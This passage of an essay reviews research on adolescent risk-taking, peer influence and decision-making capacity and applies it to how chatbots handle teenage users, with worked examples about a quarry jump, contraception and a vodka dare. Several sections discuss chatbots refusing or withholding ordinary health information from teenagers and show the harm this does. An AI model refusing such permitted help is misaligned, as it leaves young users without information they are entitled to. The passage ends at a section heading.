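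In *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking by Enhancing Activity in the Brain's Reward Circuitry* (2011), Chein, Albert and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 adolescents aged 14 to 18, 14 young adults aged 19 to 22 and 12 adults aged 24 to 29 while they played a driving game called Stoplight. The player drives along a straight track with 20 intersections, and the light turns yellow at each one. Braking causes a short delay. Driving through causes no delay if the way is clear, but a crash causes a longer delay than braking. Players earn more money for finishing faster.

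Everyone played four rounds. During two of the rounds, two friends of the same age and sex watched on a monitor in the next room. Between rounds, the friends told the player over an intercom that they were watching and had predicted how the player would do. The researchers told the friends not to say anything to sway the player, and the friends could not speak during a round.

The three age groups drove similarly when alone. Only the adolescents ran significantly more yellow lights when friends watched. That alone doesn't establish that friends affected adolescents more than the other groups, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. Chein and colleagues tested that difference directly and got a *p* value of 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They tested the adolescents' own increase with a one-tailed test,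 which looks only for a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have put the result right on the threshold. The increase in the adolescents' crashes was much clearer.

The scans showed a significant difference between age groups. Adolescents had more activity in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, another region involved in valuing rewards, when friends were watching, but the older groups did not. Adults used the lateral prefrontal cortex more than adolescents did, but friends did not affect its use at any age. Chein and colleagues concluded that friends make risks more tempting rather than weakening self-control, but acknowledged that they could not completely rule out other explanations, such as greater distraction among the adolescents.

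Another of their results has received less attention. Players who took more risks when alone tended to score higher on sensation seeking, but not on impulsiveness, the tendency to act without thinking. The game therefore seems to measure a taste for thrills more than impulsiveness. This bears directly on what a rule should say, because advice to stop and think addresses only impulsiveness.

### The average effect across experiments

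Small experiments often overestimate effects, since researchers are more likely to notice and publish striking results. A meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically, gives a better estimate. Powers and colleagues (2022) combined 186 estimates from 53 research reports, with more than 5,000 participants, to estimate how much observation by peers increases adolescents' risk-taking. The average effect was 0.16 in Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples. If watched and unwatched teenagers were paired at random, the watched one would take more risk in about 54 or 55 pairs out of 100.

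The effect of peers varies widely around the average. After allowing for chance, Powers and colleagues estimated that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.28 across experimental settings. If those effects follow a bell curve, peers make teenagers more cautious in more than a quarter of settings, and raise risk-taking by more than half a standard deviation in about one in nine. *Explore with Me* reports an example of greater caution. Adolescents pumped up a virtual balloon that might burst, and a statistical model of their choices showed a slightly lower appetite for risk when a peer watched.

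Much of the variation depends on what the peers appear to want. In a public summary reprinted in *Meta-analysis*, Powers and colleagues describe the effect as small but "much greater when peers were expressing pro-risk preferences". *Meta-analysis* goes further than the summary, saying that the effect appears only when peers value risk. In *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* (2017), Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite draw a similar conclusion from studies of young drivers. Teenagers are more likely to drive aggressively if they think their passengers expect it, but other passengers do not make their driving worse.

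Two simulator experiments fit this account. In *The Effect of Teenage Passengers on Simulated Risky Driving Among Teenagers*, drivers experienced social exclusion and then drove with a confederate (someone working for the researchers who posed as another participant). The confederate acted as either a risk-accepting or a passive passenger, and drivers generally took more risks with the risk-accepting one. Among boys, the difference appeared on two of the three measures of risky driving. *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers* used real peer groups and found that crashes were far more common when the passengers had a strong liking for risk and actively advised the driver.

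The main source for comparing adolescents with other ages is a meta-analysis by Defoe and colleagues (2015). Adolescents took more risks than adults, with a *g* of 0.37, so in a random pair the adolescent would take more risk about 60% of the time. *Meta-Analytic Evidence for a Reversal Learning Effect on the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that this gap appeared in tasks with immediate feedback. Both results fit the dual systems model. But the difference between adolescents and children was zero, and adolescents took fewer risks than children when a task offered a guaranteed safe option.

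That is a serious problem for the model, which is supposed to explain why risk-taking rises after childhood. Defoe and colleagues suggest that adolescents take more risks because they have more opportunities to do so. A nine-year-old may be just as willing as an adolescent to take a risk, but has no car, little money and an adult nearby most of the time.

The model's supporters accept part of this. Steinberg and Chein co-wrote *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?* (Rosenbaum, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2021), which starts from the observation that adolescents do not consistently take more risks than adults in laboratory experiments, although they do outside the laboratory.

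### Unknown odds and the meaning of brain activity

One explanation for the inconsistency is that experimenters often tell people the odds, whereas a teenager who accepts a dare or an unfamiliar pill rarely knows them. Tymula and colleagues (2012) offered 65 people aged 12 to 50 a series of money lotteries. In some, participants knew the chance of winning, and in others part of that information was missing. Adolescents were if anything more cautious than adults when the odds were clear, but they were more willing than adults to accept a lottery with unknown odds.

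Van den Bos and Hertwig (2017) found the same tolerance in 105 people aged 8 to 22, and this time adolescents showed more of it than both children and adults. When participants could explore the options before choosing, adolescents explored less. Both studies used small samples and modest sums of money. Still, if the result holds for physical danger, teenagers may need facts more than a calming influence, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss a risk doesn't help them learn the odds.

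Pfeifer and Allen (2012) object to how proponents of the dual systems model interpret brain scans. The ventral striatum takes part in many mental processes, so activity there does not prove that someone is responding to a reward. More activity also does not always go with more risk-taking. In Chein and colleagues' driving-game experiment, the people whose ventral striatum responded most to being watched described themselves as less able to resist peer influence, a correlation of −0.54. Pfeifer and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2011, after scanning 38 children at ages 10 and 13 as they looked at emotional faces. Those whose ventral striatum became more responsive also became more resistant to peer influence and took fewer risks. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but neither supports the simple reading that a teenager with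 a more active ventral striatum takes more risks.

This dispute has limited bearing on rules for chatbots, which can't observe activity in a user's ventral striatum. People writing the rules need to know which replies lead to safer choices, and they have to learn that from studies of behaviour, whichever account of the brain turns out to be right.

Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite's objection matters more in practice. They argue that self-control varies greatly among adolescents, but the model treats weak control as a general feature of the age group. Young people with good self-control, and friends who have it too, can probably experiment with risk without serious consequences. A rule based on the average adolescent would therefore restrict many who don't need restricting to reach a smaller group that an age limit does not identify.

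### From a driving game to a real risk

Even a large effect in a game would matter little if behaviour in the game were unrelated to behaviour outside it. Psychologists call this relationship criterion validity, and they were slow to check it for Stoplight. *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present in Males?*, a more recent test of the game, identifies only one earlier study that had compared Stoplight scores with real risk-taking, and that study involved older adolescents.

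Evidence from adults suggests that such tasks are generally poor measures of risk-taking. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults. Answers to questionnaires agreed reasonably well with one another and with reports of real behaviour. Scores on games and gambles agreed poorly with the questionnaires and even with one another. A person who runs yellow lights in a driving game may be careful in a balloon-inflating game, and neither score is a good guide to whether that person drinks and drives.

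As part of the 11-country project, Duell and colleagues (2018) compared scores on Stoplight and a balloon game with participants' reports of their own smoking, fighting and other risks. Age patterns were more alike across countries in the games than in reported risk-taking, and reported health risks peaked later than risk-taking in the games. Local opportunities and customs presumably account for part of the difference.

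*The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self-Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, a 2025 systematic review, warns against automatically treating drinking, drug use or sex as failures of self-control, because adolescents may choose these things deliberately and go to great lengths to do them. Some risks are also good for adolescents, such as auditioning for a play or standing up for a friend. Laboratory games can support the general claim that social circumstances affect adolescents' choices, but they are a poor basis for predicting which teenager will act on a dangerous idea or for setting the threshold for a chatbot to intervene.

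### Two instructions for one dangerous challenge

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that people from his school are jumping off a cliff into a flooded quarry and posting the videos. He is going on Saturday and asks for tips. Based on the dual systems model, the chatbot might slow the exchange and make it less emotionally charged.

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologist Valerie Reyna developed with Charles Brainerd, holds that people store information in two forms: the exact details, such as a probability, and the gist, or simple meaning. It also holds that people rely more on gist as they gain experience. An adult deciding whether to jump into a quarry thinks "I could end up paralysed" and walks away without calculating anything. A teenager is more likely to weigh the danger against the fun, which can favour jumping. If he thinks the chance of serious injury is 1 in 1,000, and that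 the injury would be 500 times as bad as the jump is good, the expected harm is only half the expected pleasure. On this theory, careful thinking leads him to take the risk, so precise odds may do little to stop him.

Written as instructions for a model, the two theories might produce:

- **Dual systems:** Reply briefly and calmly, without jokes or praise for courage. Ask who will be there and whether anyone will be filming. Encourage the user to decide at home before Saturday, and help him prepare something to say if his friends push him to jump.
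- **Fuzzy-trace:** Begin with the bottom line: nobody can see what is under the water, and one bad landing can paralyse you. Do not give percentages or weigh the fun against the danger. Explain in two sentences why the danger is real.

A model could combine parts of both instructions, but it has to choose what to say first. Asking about the friends first delays the warning, while starting with paralysis raises the emotional charge that the dual systems instruction is meant to lower. A grader who worked from one instruction would also mark down a reply that followed the other well.

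The dual systems instruction has a timing problem. If he is asking from his bedroom on Tuesday, he is already in cold conditions, and slowing him down achieves little. The prepared excuse is the useful part, because he can use it in the hot conditions on Saturday. If the thrill is what attracts him, as the link between Stoplight and sensation seeking suggests, he may want to jump just as much after a night's sleep. Offering to find a supervised place to jump or dive might then work better than a delay.

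He can also remember a clear bottom line at the top of the cliff, but if he has watched 20 videos in which everyone surfaced laughing, the jump will still seem safe to him. People tend to underweight rare events when they learn the odds from experience, and the videos are a biased sample if the worst jumps never appear online. The instruction would probably be stronger if the model also explained this.

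Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the gist approach. Reyna and Mills (2014) randomly assigned 734 adolescents to a standard sex-education course, a version rewritten to emphasise gist, or an unrelated course, and the rewritten version did better than the standard one on several outcomes. However, a course taught by a teacher over many hours is very different from a single chatbot reply. Defoe and colleagues' results also only partly support fuzzy-trace theory. As the theory predicts, adolescents took fewer risks than children when a safe option was available, but children did not take more risks overall, which the theory also predicts.

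The studies of unknown odds suggest that clear probabilities make adolescents more cautious, but fuzzy-trace theory implies that a warning should not lead with them. Here the chatbot has no probability to give, because nobody knows the chance of injury at this particular quarry and any percentage would be invented. It can say that the depth is unknown, which both fills in the missing information and states the gist.

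If Defoe and colleagues are right about opportunity, the chatbot should also not tell him how to get past the fence. This is the closest the research on risk-taking comes to supporting a prohibition. It applies to practical help that the teenager could not easily find elsewhere, and gives no reason to refuse to discuss the jump.

### Whether a chatbot counts as a peer

In most experiments on social influence, another young person was watching the participant, or the participant believed so. A teenager typing to a chatbot may be alone, and in Chein and colleagues' experiment, adolescents drove like adults when they played the driving game alone. Taken at face value, that result is a reason not to treat teenagers differently in many ordinary conversations. To apply the peer research to chatbots, a company has to show either that a human audience is involved or that the chatbot can take the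 place of one.

A chatbot user sometimes has a human audience. The boy may have friends looking over his shoulder, and the people who will later see his video are also an audience. In Chein and colleagues' study, the participants' friends were in the next room, and *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers*, a 2024 review, describes a field that studies the "perceived presence" of peers as well as their actual presence. This is a good reason for the chatbot to ask about filming. But a planned video is not the same as a friend watching at the moment of decision, and pupils asking about homework or medicines usually have no audience.

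Whether a chatbot can act as a peer depends on the kind of influence. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) distinguishes presence, norms (what others seem to approve of) and feedback. A chatbot probably can't influence adolescents by presence in the way the friends in the Stoplight experiment could. Those friends could admire or tease the player at school the next day, while a chatbot can't change anyone's standing there. In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, but this doesn't show that they take more risks because of it.

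Chatbots do, however, give feedback and approval in words. "That sounds epic, you've got this" is close to what a passenger who likes risk might say. The passenger experiment with confederates suggests that encouragement need not come from an old friend to have an effect, although the confederates were human and of a similar age to the participants.

The closest laboratory comparison is *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, in which people gambled privately, while virtual peers watched, or after those peers gave them advice. Being watched did not change people's choices, but advice did on the riskiest gambles, and adults followed risky advice more than adolescents did. If chatbots work the same way, their advice matters more than their presence, and a rule against encouraging dangerous stunts should protect adults too.

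Researchers could directly test the missing step, whether a chatbot affects risk-taking as a friend does. They could have teenagers and adults play a risk game alone, with a friend watching, with a chatbot that comments neutrally, and with a chatbot that cheers them on. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two separate groups, the study would need about 600 people in each. If everyone played under both conditions and the two scores correlated at 0.5, about 300 people would be enough, which is more than 20 times the number of adolescents whom Chein and colleagues scanned.

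## Studies of reasoning and the capacity to decide

Teenagers ask chatbots many questions when they are not excited and no one is watching. A girl who wants to know how the contraceptive pill compares with an implant has to understand the options and weigh them, and psychologists have studied for more than four decades whether people her age can do that. If a company withholds health information from her because it assumes she might misunderstand or misuse it, these studies can partly test that assumption.

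### How researchers measure the ability to decide

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and express a particular choice. Doctors judge it for that choice and not in general, so a 13-year-old may be able to decide about a vaccination but not about joining a cancer trial. Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues (2017), in *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents*, divide it into four abilities. Applied to a girl who is considering the pill, they are:

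- expressing a choice: she can say whether she wants it;
- understanding: she can explain what the pill does and what side effects it may have;
- reasoning: she can compare it with other methods and work out what might happen if she forgets to take it;
- appreciation: she recognises that the facts apply to her, and that she could become pregnant.

The best-known way to measure these abilities is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool (MacCAT), a structured interview first developed for adults. The interviewer explains a treatment or a research study, asks the patient to describe it in their own words, and then asks what they would choose and why. Researchers used a version of it with patients aged 6 to 18 who were deciding whether to take part in clinical research. Those older than 11.2 years were generally competent, and those younger than 9.6 generally were not.

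Everyone covered by OpenAI's U18 Principles is older than 11.2 years, but Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues treat that age as a guide to what children can do in favourable circumstances. They distinguish capacity from competence, which also depends on the situation, because stress or pressure from friends can stop people from using their abilities.

The age limits are also less exact than the decimals suggest. To check the interview, researchers need to know which children are competent, and experts often disagree about that. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* describes a pilot with 17 young patients who were eligible for a genetic test for heart disease. Experts classed 12 of them as competent, and the interview classed 16 as competent. The two methods agreed on 76% of the patients, but they would have agreed on about 68% by chance because both classed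 most patients as competent. The experts disagreed with one another in most cases.

*Medical staff’s sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes another small study, of 12 children aged 7 to 12 with attention or behaviour disorders. Clinicians considered all of them competent, but none were classed as competent on the interview. *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children’s decision-making competence?* points out that most other studies of children's competence have measured only one of its dimensions.

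### Treatment choices at 9, 14, 18 and 21

The classic comparison of age groups is Weithorn and Campbell's *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982). They presented hypothetical medical problems to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 and scored their answers against four legal standards of competence. Overall, the 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but they tended to prefer the same sensible treatments. Because a child can make a good choice without being able to explain it, researchers ask for reasons as well as answers.

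With 24 people at each age, the study could reliably detect only large differences, with a *d* of about 0.8 or more. Defoe and colleagues' meta-analysis found a gap in risk-taking between adolescents and adults of 0.37. If 14-year-olds' reasoning had lagged behind adults' by that much, a study this small would have missed it about three times in four. The result fits the view that 14-year-olds reason as well as adults, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

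The participants also didn't have to live with their choices. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues describe Elsa, a girl with diabetes who at 10 could adjust her own insulin pump with only general supervision. At 12 she moved to a new school, hid her illness from her friends and often took off the pump. She was friendly and apologetic at the doctor's office and promised to do better, but at 14 she needed intensive care, and at 16 she needed it again after drinking heavily. She would probably have passed an interview about insulin at any of those ages, so an interview in a quiet office can miss problems like hers, though one story can't show how common they are.

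Results for medical choices don't automatically apply to other decisions. A 14-year-old who can weigh up two medicines may not be ready to weigh up a plea bargain. Grisso and colleagues (2003) tested 927 adolescents and 466 young adults on the abilities a defendant needs to stand trial. Those aged 15 and younger did worse than the adults, and more of them were as impaired as people whom courts find unfit for trial. Adolescents were also more likely than adults to comply with authority in their choices, for example about plea agreements.

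### The maturity gap

*Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared reasoning with self-restraint in more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30. Its data come from the same 11-country project as Steinberg's curves for sensation seeking and self-regulation, so the two studies are not independent.

They combined three tests into a score for cognitive capacity: repeating digits backwards, a working-memory task, and naming as many words as possible in a minute. The score for psychosocial maturity combined four measures:

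- a questionnaire about resisting peer influence;
- choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later;
- a card game in which players learn to avoid decks that lose money over time;
- the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the researchers recorded how long people waited before their first move.

Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole age range. Icenogle and colleagues call this difference a "maturity gap". They propose one legal age boundary, perhaps 16, for decisions people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and another at 18 or later for decisions in which immaturity may distort judgement.

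When maturity rises in a straight line with age, the trend gives no more reason to set a threshold at 18 than at 25. Age also accounted for only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. Based on that figure, a randomly chosen 16-year-old would score as more mature than a randomly chosen 22-year-old about 41% of the time.

The pattern also varied between countries. Cognitive capacity levelled off at around age 16 everywhere except Jordan, but psychosocial maturity was not clearly related to age in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-20s. In *COMING OF AGE*, her dissertation on the same data, Icenogle (2018) reports that in some countries self-regulation reached adult levels at the same age as cognitive capacity, or earlier. She considers separate age boundaries reasonable "at least in the U.S." and calls the implications for other countries unclear. A company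 that applies one set of teenage rules worldwide can't assume that psychosocial maturity lags behind cognitive capacity everywhere, as it does in the U.S.

The study was cross-sectional and tested each person once. If a country's schools had improved, its 15-year-olds might do as well as its 28-year-olds because of better teaching, and reasoning would seem to stop developing earlier than it does. Staff tested people individually, at home, at school or in another place the participant chose. They measured traits that should matter under pressure but did not put anyone under pressure from friends.

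Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, looked more closely at when executive function stops improving. Executive function is a set of skills for pursuing a goal, such as planning, keeping information in mind and holding back an automatic response. In one test of holding back a response, a light appears and the participant must look away from it. The researchers combined four American datasets, which covered 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and included 23 measures of accuracy or speed.

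Performance improved quickly between ages 10 and 15, more slowly until 18, and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. Accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year from 10 to 15 but by only 0.02 a year from 18 to 20, and on average more than 95% of the improvement came before 18. The later plateau conflicts less with Icenogle and colleagues' figure of 16 than it seems to, because a very large study can detect small gains that make little practical difference.

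Two of the four datasets followed the same people over several visits, which reduces the problem of comparing people from different generations. But these two datasets include only 1,027 of the participants, and people who repeat a test may improve through practice. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues adjusted for practice and found a similar pattern in people tested once. The researchers deliberately used emotionally neutral tasks, so the plateau they found is weak evidence about self-control in an argument or at a party.

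It also describes an average across people and tests. Scores on different measures correlated at only about 0.26, so someone who plans well may be poor at stopping an impulse. The skills may not develop as a unit either. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, which followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18, describes three distinct skills from about age 11 to 15, after which two of them merged.

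### The dispute over two court briefs

The difference between reasoning and self-restraint became a public controversy because of two US Supreme Court briefs by the American Psychological Association (APA), which later reviewed a draft of OpenAI's U18 Principles. In *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), the APA opposed a law that required minors to notify both parents before an abortion, arguing that adolescents could make that decision competently. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it argued that people who committed murder before 18 were too immature to deserve the death penalty. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Roper*, accused the APA of contradicting itself.

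In *American Psychologist* in 2009, Laurence Steinberg, Elizabeth Cauffman and three colleagues argued that the same 16-year-old can be competent to decide about an abortion but immature when committing a violent crime, if reasoning matures by about 16 and self-restraint matures later. A girl considering an abortion usually has time to think and can consult adults (cold conditions), while a teenager who commits a violent crime is more often acting on impulse, with friends present or emotions running high (hot conditions). Their American data showed reasoning maturing before self-restraint, and Icenogle and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in 11 countries.

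The argument removes the logical contradiction, but actual cases do not always fit its two categories. Christopher Simmons, the defendant in *Roper*, was 17 and had discussed the crime with friends beforehand. A pregnant 15-year-old may be frightened, short of time and under pressure from her boyfriend. The courts were also deciding separate questions, since whether a minor can choose a medical treatment is different from how much blame a minor deserves for a murder, even if every ability matures at the same age.

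In *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009) argued that Steinberg and colleagues had tested only a segment of each ability, which made the age patterns misleading. On a times tables test, for example, people seem to stop improving at mathematics at about 12, because most of them already get everything right, but on a calculus test they improve for years longer. Fischer and colleagues wrote that other tests could easily reverse the result, so that reasoning would appear to develop well into adulthood and psychosocial abilities would appear to stop developing at 16. They also objected that the tasks had little connection to adolescents' real lives.

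Later research only partly resolves this. Icenogle and colleagues reused some of the 2009 tasks, so their agreement with the earlier study doesn't show that the tasks were well chosen. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues' results are more helpful, because response times, which have no maximum score, also levelled off. But the two teams classified similar puzzles differently. Icenogle and colleagues counted the time before the first move in the Tower of London towards psychosocial maturity, while Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used a similar puzzle to test planning, as part of executive function. The size of the maturity gap therefore depends partly on how researchers classify the tests.

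Researchers have not yet settled whether real-life pressure impairs teenagers' judgement more than adults'. To find out, they would need to give teenagers and adults the same realistic decision twice, once in calm conditions and once under pressure, and see whether the teenagers' judgement suffered more. For now, the evidence that most people in their mid-teens can understand and weigh information in calm conditions is stronger than the evidence about how far pressure undermines that ability.

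### Gillick competence

English law has a rule based on understanding instead of age. In the early 1980s Victoria Gillick, a mother, challenged government guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her in 1985, holding that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough intelligence and understanding to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. Lawyers call this Gillick competence. People aged 16 and 17 can already consent to treatment under a 1969 law, so the test matters mainly for younger patients.

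The test has no fixed minimum age, and a doctor applies it to each decision separately. A 14-year-old might pass it for the contraceptive pill but not for a complicated operation. American law has a similar idea, called the mature minor doctrine. National Register's *Involving Minors in Decisions About Medical and Mental Health Care* (2021) describes it as letting minors consent to treatment, or refuse it, if they can understand and appreciate the consequences. Most states also have laws that let minors consent to certain kinds of care on their own, usually reproductive or mental health care.

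A chatbot can't copy this procedure exactly. A doctor can watch a patient's face, ask follow-up questions and arrange another appointment, whereas a chatbot may get one typed sentence. A chatbot also doesn't prescribe anything. A girl who asks it how the pill works is gathering the information she will need to show a doctor that she understands it. In a MacCAT interview, the interviewer explains the treatment before testing the patient's understanding. A chatbot that demanded proof of understanding before explaining anything would reverse this order, and one that refused to explain could leave her less able to decide.

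### One 16-year-old at 4 p.m. and at 2 a.m.

Suppose a 16-year-old girl asks a chatbot at four in the afternoon how the pill and the implant compare. She is at home, has no appointment yet and wants to know about side effects. These are cold conditions, and the research gives little reason to think she will understand the answer less well than a 20-year-old. The chatbot should compare the methods' effectiveness and side effects, mention that neither protects against sexually transmitted infections, and explain where she can get them.

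At two in the morning the same girl writes that her friends have dared her to finish half a bottle of vodka in one go. They are waiting, and she wants to know if she'll be OK. She may know that alcohol is dangerous, but she lacks time, quiet and an easy way to refuse. A useful reply might be: "Don't. That much at once can stop your breathing. Say you feel sick and put the bottle down." It should add that if anyone who has been drinking is hard to wake or breathing slowly, she must call an ambulance and stay with them.

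A rule that produces both replies could have four parts:

- Answer health questions accurately and fully at any hour.
- If the user seems about to do something that could cause serious harm, and other people, a deadline, strong emotion or alcohol is pushing them towards it, state the danger in a few short sentences and offer a way out they can use at once.
- Do not help with the dangerous act, but always give emergency information.
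- If the situation is unclear, ask one question, and do not withhold health information while waiting for the answer.

This rule has no age requirement. The undergraduates in Gardner and Steinberg's study also took more risks when peers were present, and a 19-year-old in the same situation with the bottle needs the same reply. A company could still apply the rule more readily to younger users, but the situation is the reason for the short, firm answer.

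To follow the rule, a model would have to recognise several signals, and most of them can mislead it.

| Signal | Where a model might find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Phrases such as "they're waiting" or "tonight" | Some medical questions are urgent and need a fast, full answer |
| Other people | Mentions of friends, a dare or filming | The friend may be helping her find a clinic |
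| Emotion or alcohol | Wording, spelling, or a direct statement | Some teenagers type carelessly when they are calm and sober |
| Late hour | The device's clock, if the company passes the time to the model | She may have waited until her family was asleep to ask something private |
| Serious harm | The request itself | Coursework and fiction can contain the same words |

The capacity studies in this section tested people, so they don't show whether a chatbot can read these signals, but they do suggest that the task is hard. A developer teaching a model to recognise impaired judgement would need people to label examples consistently, and in the genetic-testing pilot, trained experts disagreed about most of the young patients. Egal and Taskin's review of safety categories also showed that safety systems have taken little account of the user's circumstances. Researchers could test a model directly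 by collecting real messages from teenagers, asking the senders afterwards whether they had felt rushed or pressured, and checking how often the model could tell from the messages.

Even a fairly good detector would often flag the wrong messages, because most late-night messages are not about dares. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages come from teenagers under dangerous pressure, and the model recognises 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would then flag 16 messages correctly and 98 incorrectly. If a flag only makes the reply shorter and adds a question about who else is there, the 98 users lose very little. If it triggers a refusal, those 98 go without help, and the 16 under pressure may also be denied information they need.

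Over-restriction is especially harmful when the question is about health. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* describes two errors in judging young patients: leaving complex decisions to children who can't make them, and excluding children who can. When the subject is contraception, other people can often catch the first error. A girl who misunderstands a chatbot's explanation of the implant still has to see a clinician to get one, and the clinician can correct her. But if the chatbot refuses to answer and she gives up and has sex without protection, nobody can correct the second error. In the vodka example, there may be no sensible adult to step in before she drinks, which justifies a firmer reply however well she reasons.

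The hardest case for a rule based on the situation combines the two conversations. At 2 a.m. the girl writes that a condom has just broken, she is panicking, and her boyfriend is telling her not to worry. The hour, her panic and her boyfriend's pressure all suggest hot conditions, in which a cautious designer might want the chatbot to slow her down. But emergency contraceptive pills work better the sooner she takes them, so she needs to know that night which pill to ask for and where to get it.

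## Studies of autonomy, respect and telling parents

A girl whose condom broke benefits from information about emergency contraception only if she asks for it and acts on the answer. Fear that her parents will find out may stop her asking, and the way a chatbot speaks to her may affect whether she acts. OpenAI's commitment to treat teenagers as teenagers is partly a rule about tone. Its rule on hiding unsafe behaviour and its notifications to parents concern when adults should become involved.

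### Autonomy support and reactance

Autonomy support is guidance that gives reasons and leaves room for choice, instead of commanding or shaming. It is central to self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci argue that people keep up a behaviour better when they feel they have chosen it. Reactance is resistance to perceived control. Jack Brehm, who proposed reactance theory in 1966, held that people who feel they are losing a freedom want to restore it, sometimes by doing the forbidden thing. For example, a boy who is thinking about giving up vaping may carry on because someone ordered him to stop.

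Yeager, Dahl and Dweck (2018) argue in *Why Interventions to Influence Adolescent Behavior Often Fail but Could Succeed* that adolescents care more than children do about status (their rank among other people) and respect (whether others grant them the rights they expect). They attribute this to puberty, changes of school and a growing awareness of what others think. In one study they cite, young people considered a principal who suppressed a pupil's article criticising the school rules. About half of those aged 8 to 12 thought the principal should have respected the pupil's choice, compared with nearly three quarters of those aged 14 to 16. If Yeager and colleagues are right, a teenager who already knows that smoking is dangerous may take another lecture about it as an insult.

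Their argument would explain why many school programmes work less well on teenagers. Anti-bullying programmes had a small benefit up to early adolescence (*d* of 0.13) and almost none from eighth grade, when American pupils are 13 or 14 (*d* of 0.01). Programmes against obesity and depression also did little for this age group on average. However, only the bullying analysis compared age groups within the same studies, so in the other analyses the older pupils may have had worse programmes. Yeager and colleagues also point out that teenage bullies are often popular and socially skilled, and bully to gain status. Lessons in social skills would not remove that motive, even if a teacher delivered them respectfully.

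### The healthy-eating experiments

Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues (2016) tried to make healthy eating a way for teenagers to gain respect. They randomly assigned more than 450 eighth-graders at a Texas middle school to three groups. One group read an exposé of the food industry describing companies that paid scientists to make junk food addictive and executives who would not let their own children eat it. These pupils also read angry comments from older students, then wrote to a future pupil about how they planned to rebel by eating well. A second group had a standard lesson on the long-term benefits of a good diet, and a third had no lesson on healthy eating. The exercises took about half an hour.

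The exposé presented healthier eating as a way to "make your own decisions and fight against injustice and hypocrisy", in the words of Life & Letters' *We're Not Going to Eat It* (2016). The next day the principal rewarded the whole year group for good behaviour with a snack from a menu that included fruit, nuts, water, Oreos and Coca-Cola. Pupils who had read the exposé chose 3.6 grams less sugar than the others, a reduction of 9% (*d* = 0.20). If one pupil were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the exposé would choose less sugar about 56 times in 100. The standard health lesson did no better than no lesson.

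These pupils chose real snacks without knowing that the offer was part of an experiment, so the result is more convincing than one from a questionnaire about their plans. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Pupils who read the exposé reported more respect for healthy eaters, but the published coefficients imply that this accounted for only about a quarter of the difference between the exposé and the standard lesson.

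In 2019, Bryan, Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa published a second experiment, which tested whether the effect would last. It involved 362 eighth-graders, according to Science News Explores' *Youthful rebellion leads some teens to eat better*. Half read an exposé and then drew graffiti on food advertisements to make them truthful, while the rest had conventional health lessons. The researchers tracked the pupils' school cafeteria purchases for three months. Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing* reports that boys in the exposé group bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks than boys in the comparison group.

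Girls bought about the same amount whichever lesson they had, so the experiment could not show whether both lessons worked on them or neither did. The researchers suspected that the conventional lesson might have influenced girls by mentioning calories, which can add to the pressure to be thin. A chatbot that copied that lesson could therefore improve a girl's diet by adding to this pressure, which OpenAI's rules on body image are meant to guard against.

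*Wanting to matter and learning to care*, a 2024 review, presents the 2019 experiment as a success for messages that honour teenagers' desire for respect. A later trial in Spain, reported in *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025), was less encouraging. Researchers randomly assigned classrooms in three schools, with 592 pupils aged 12 to 16, to the exposé or a conventional lesson. The exposé did not reduce pupils' reported intake of unhealthy food. After a week, it had raised their reported intake of fruit and vegetables by about a quarter of a serving a day relative to the comparison group, but this gain had disappeared by three months.

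The Spanish pupils had 50 minutes of lessons on one day, compared with 100 minutes over two days in Texas. The Spanish researchers also relied on pupils' memories of what they had eaten, while the Texas team had cafeteria records. The earlier result may still hold for the longer course, but a chatbot's reply takes less than a minute to read, so the shorter version is the better guide to what a single reply could achieve. The Spanish teenagers' most common reason for eating junk food was that it tasted good, which an exposé does not change.

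### Whether tone matters on its own

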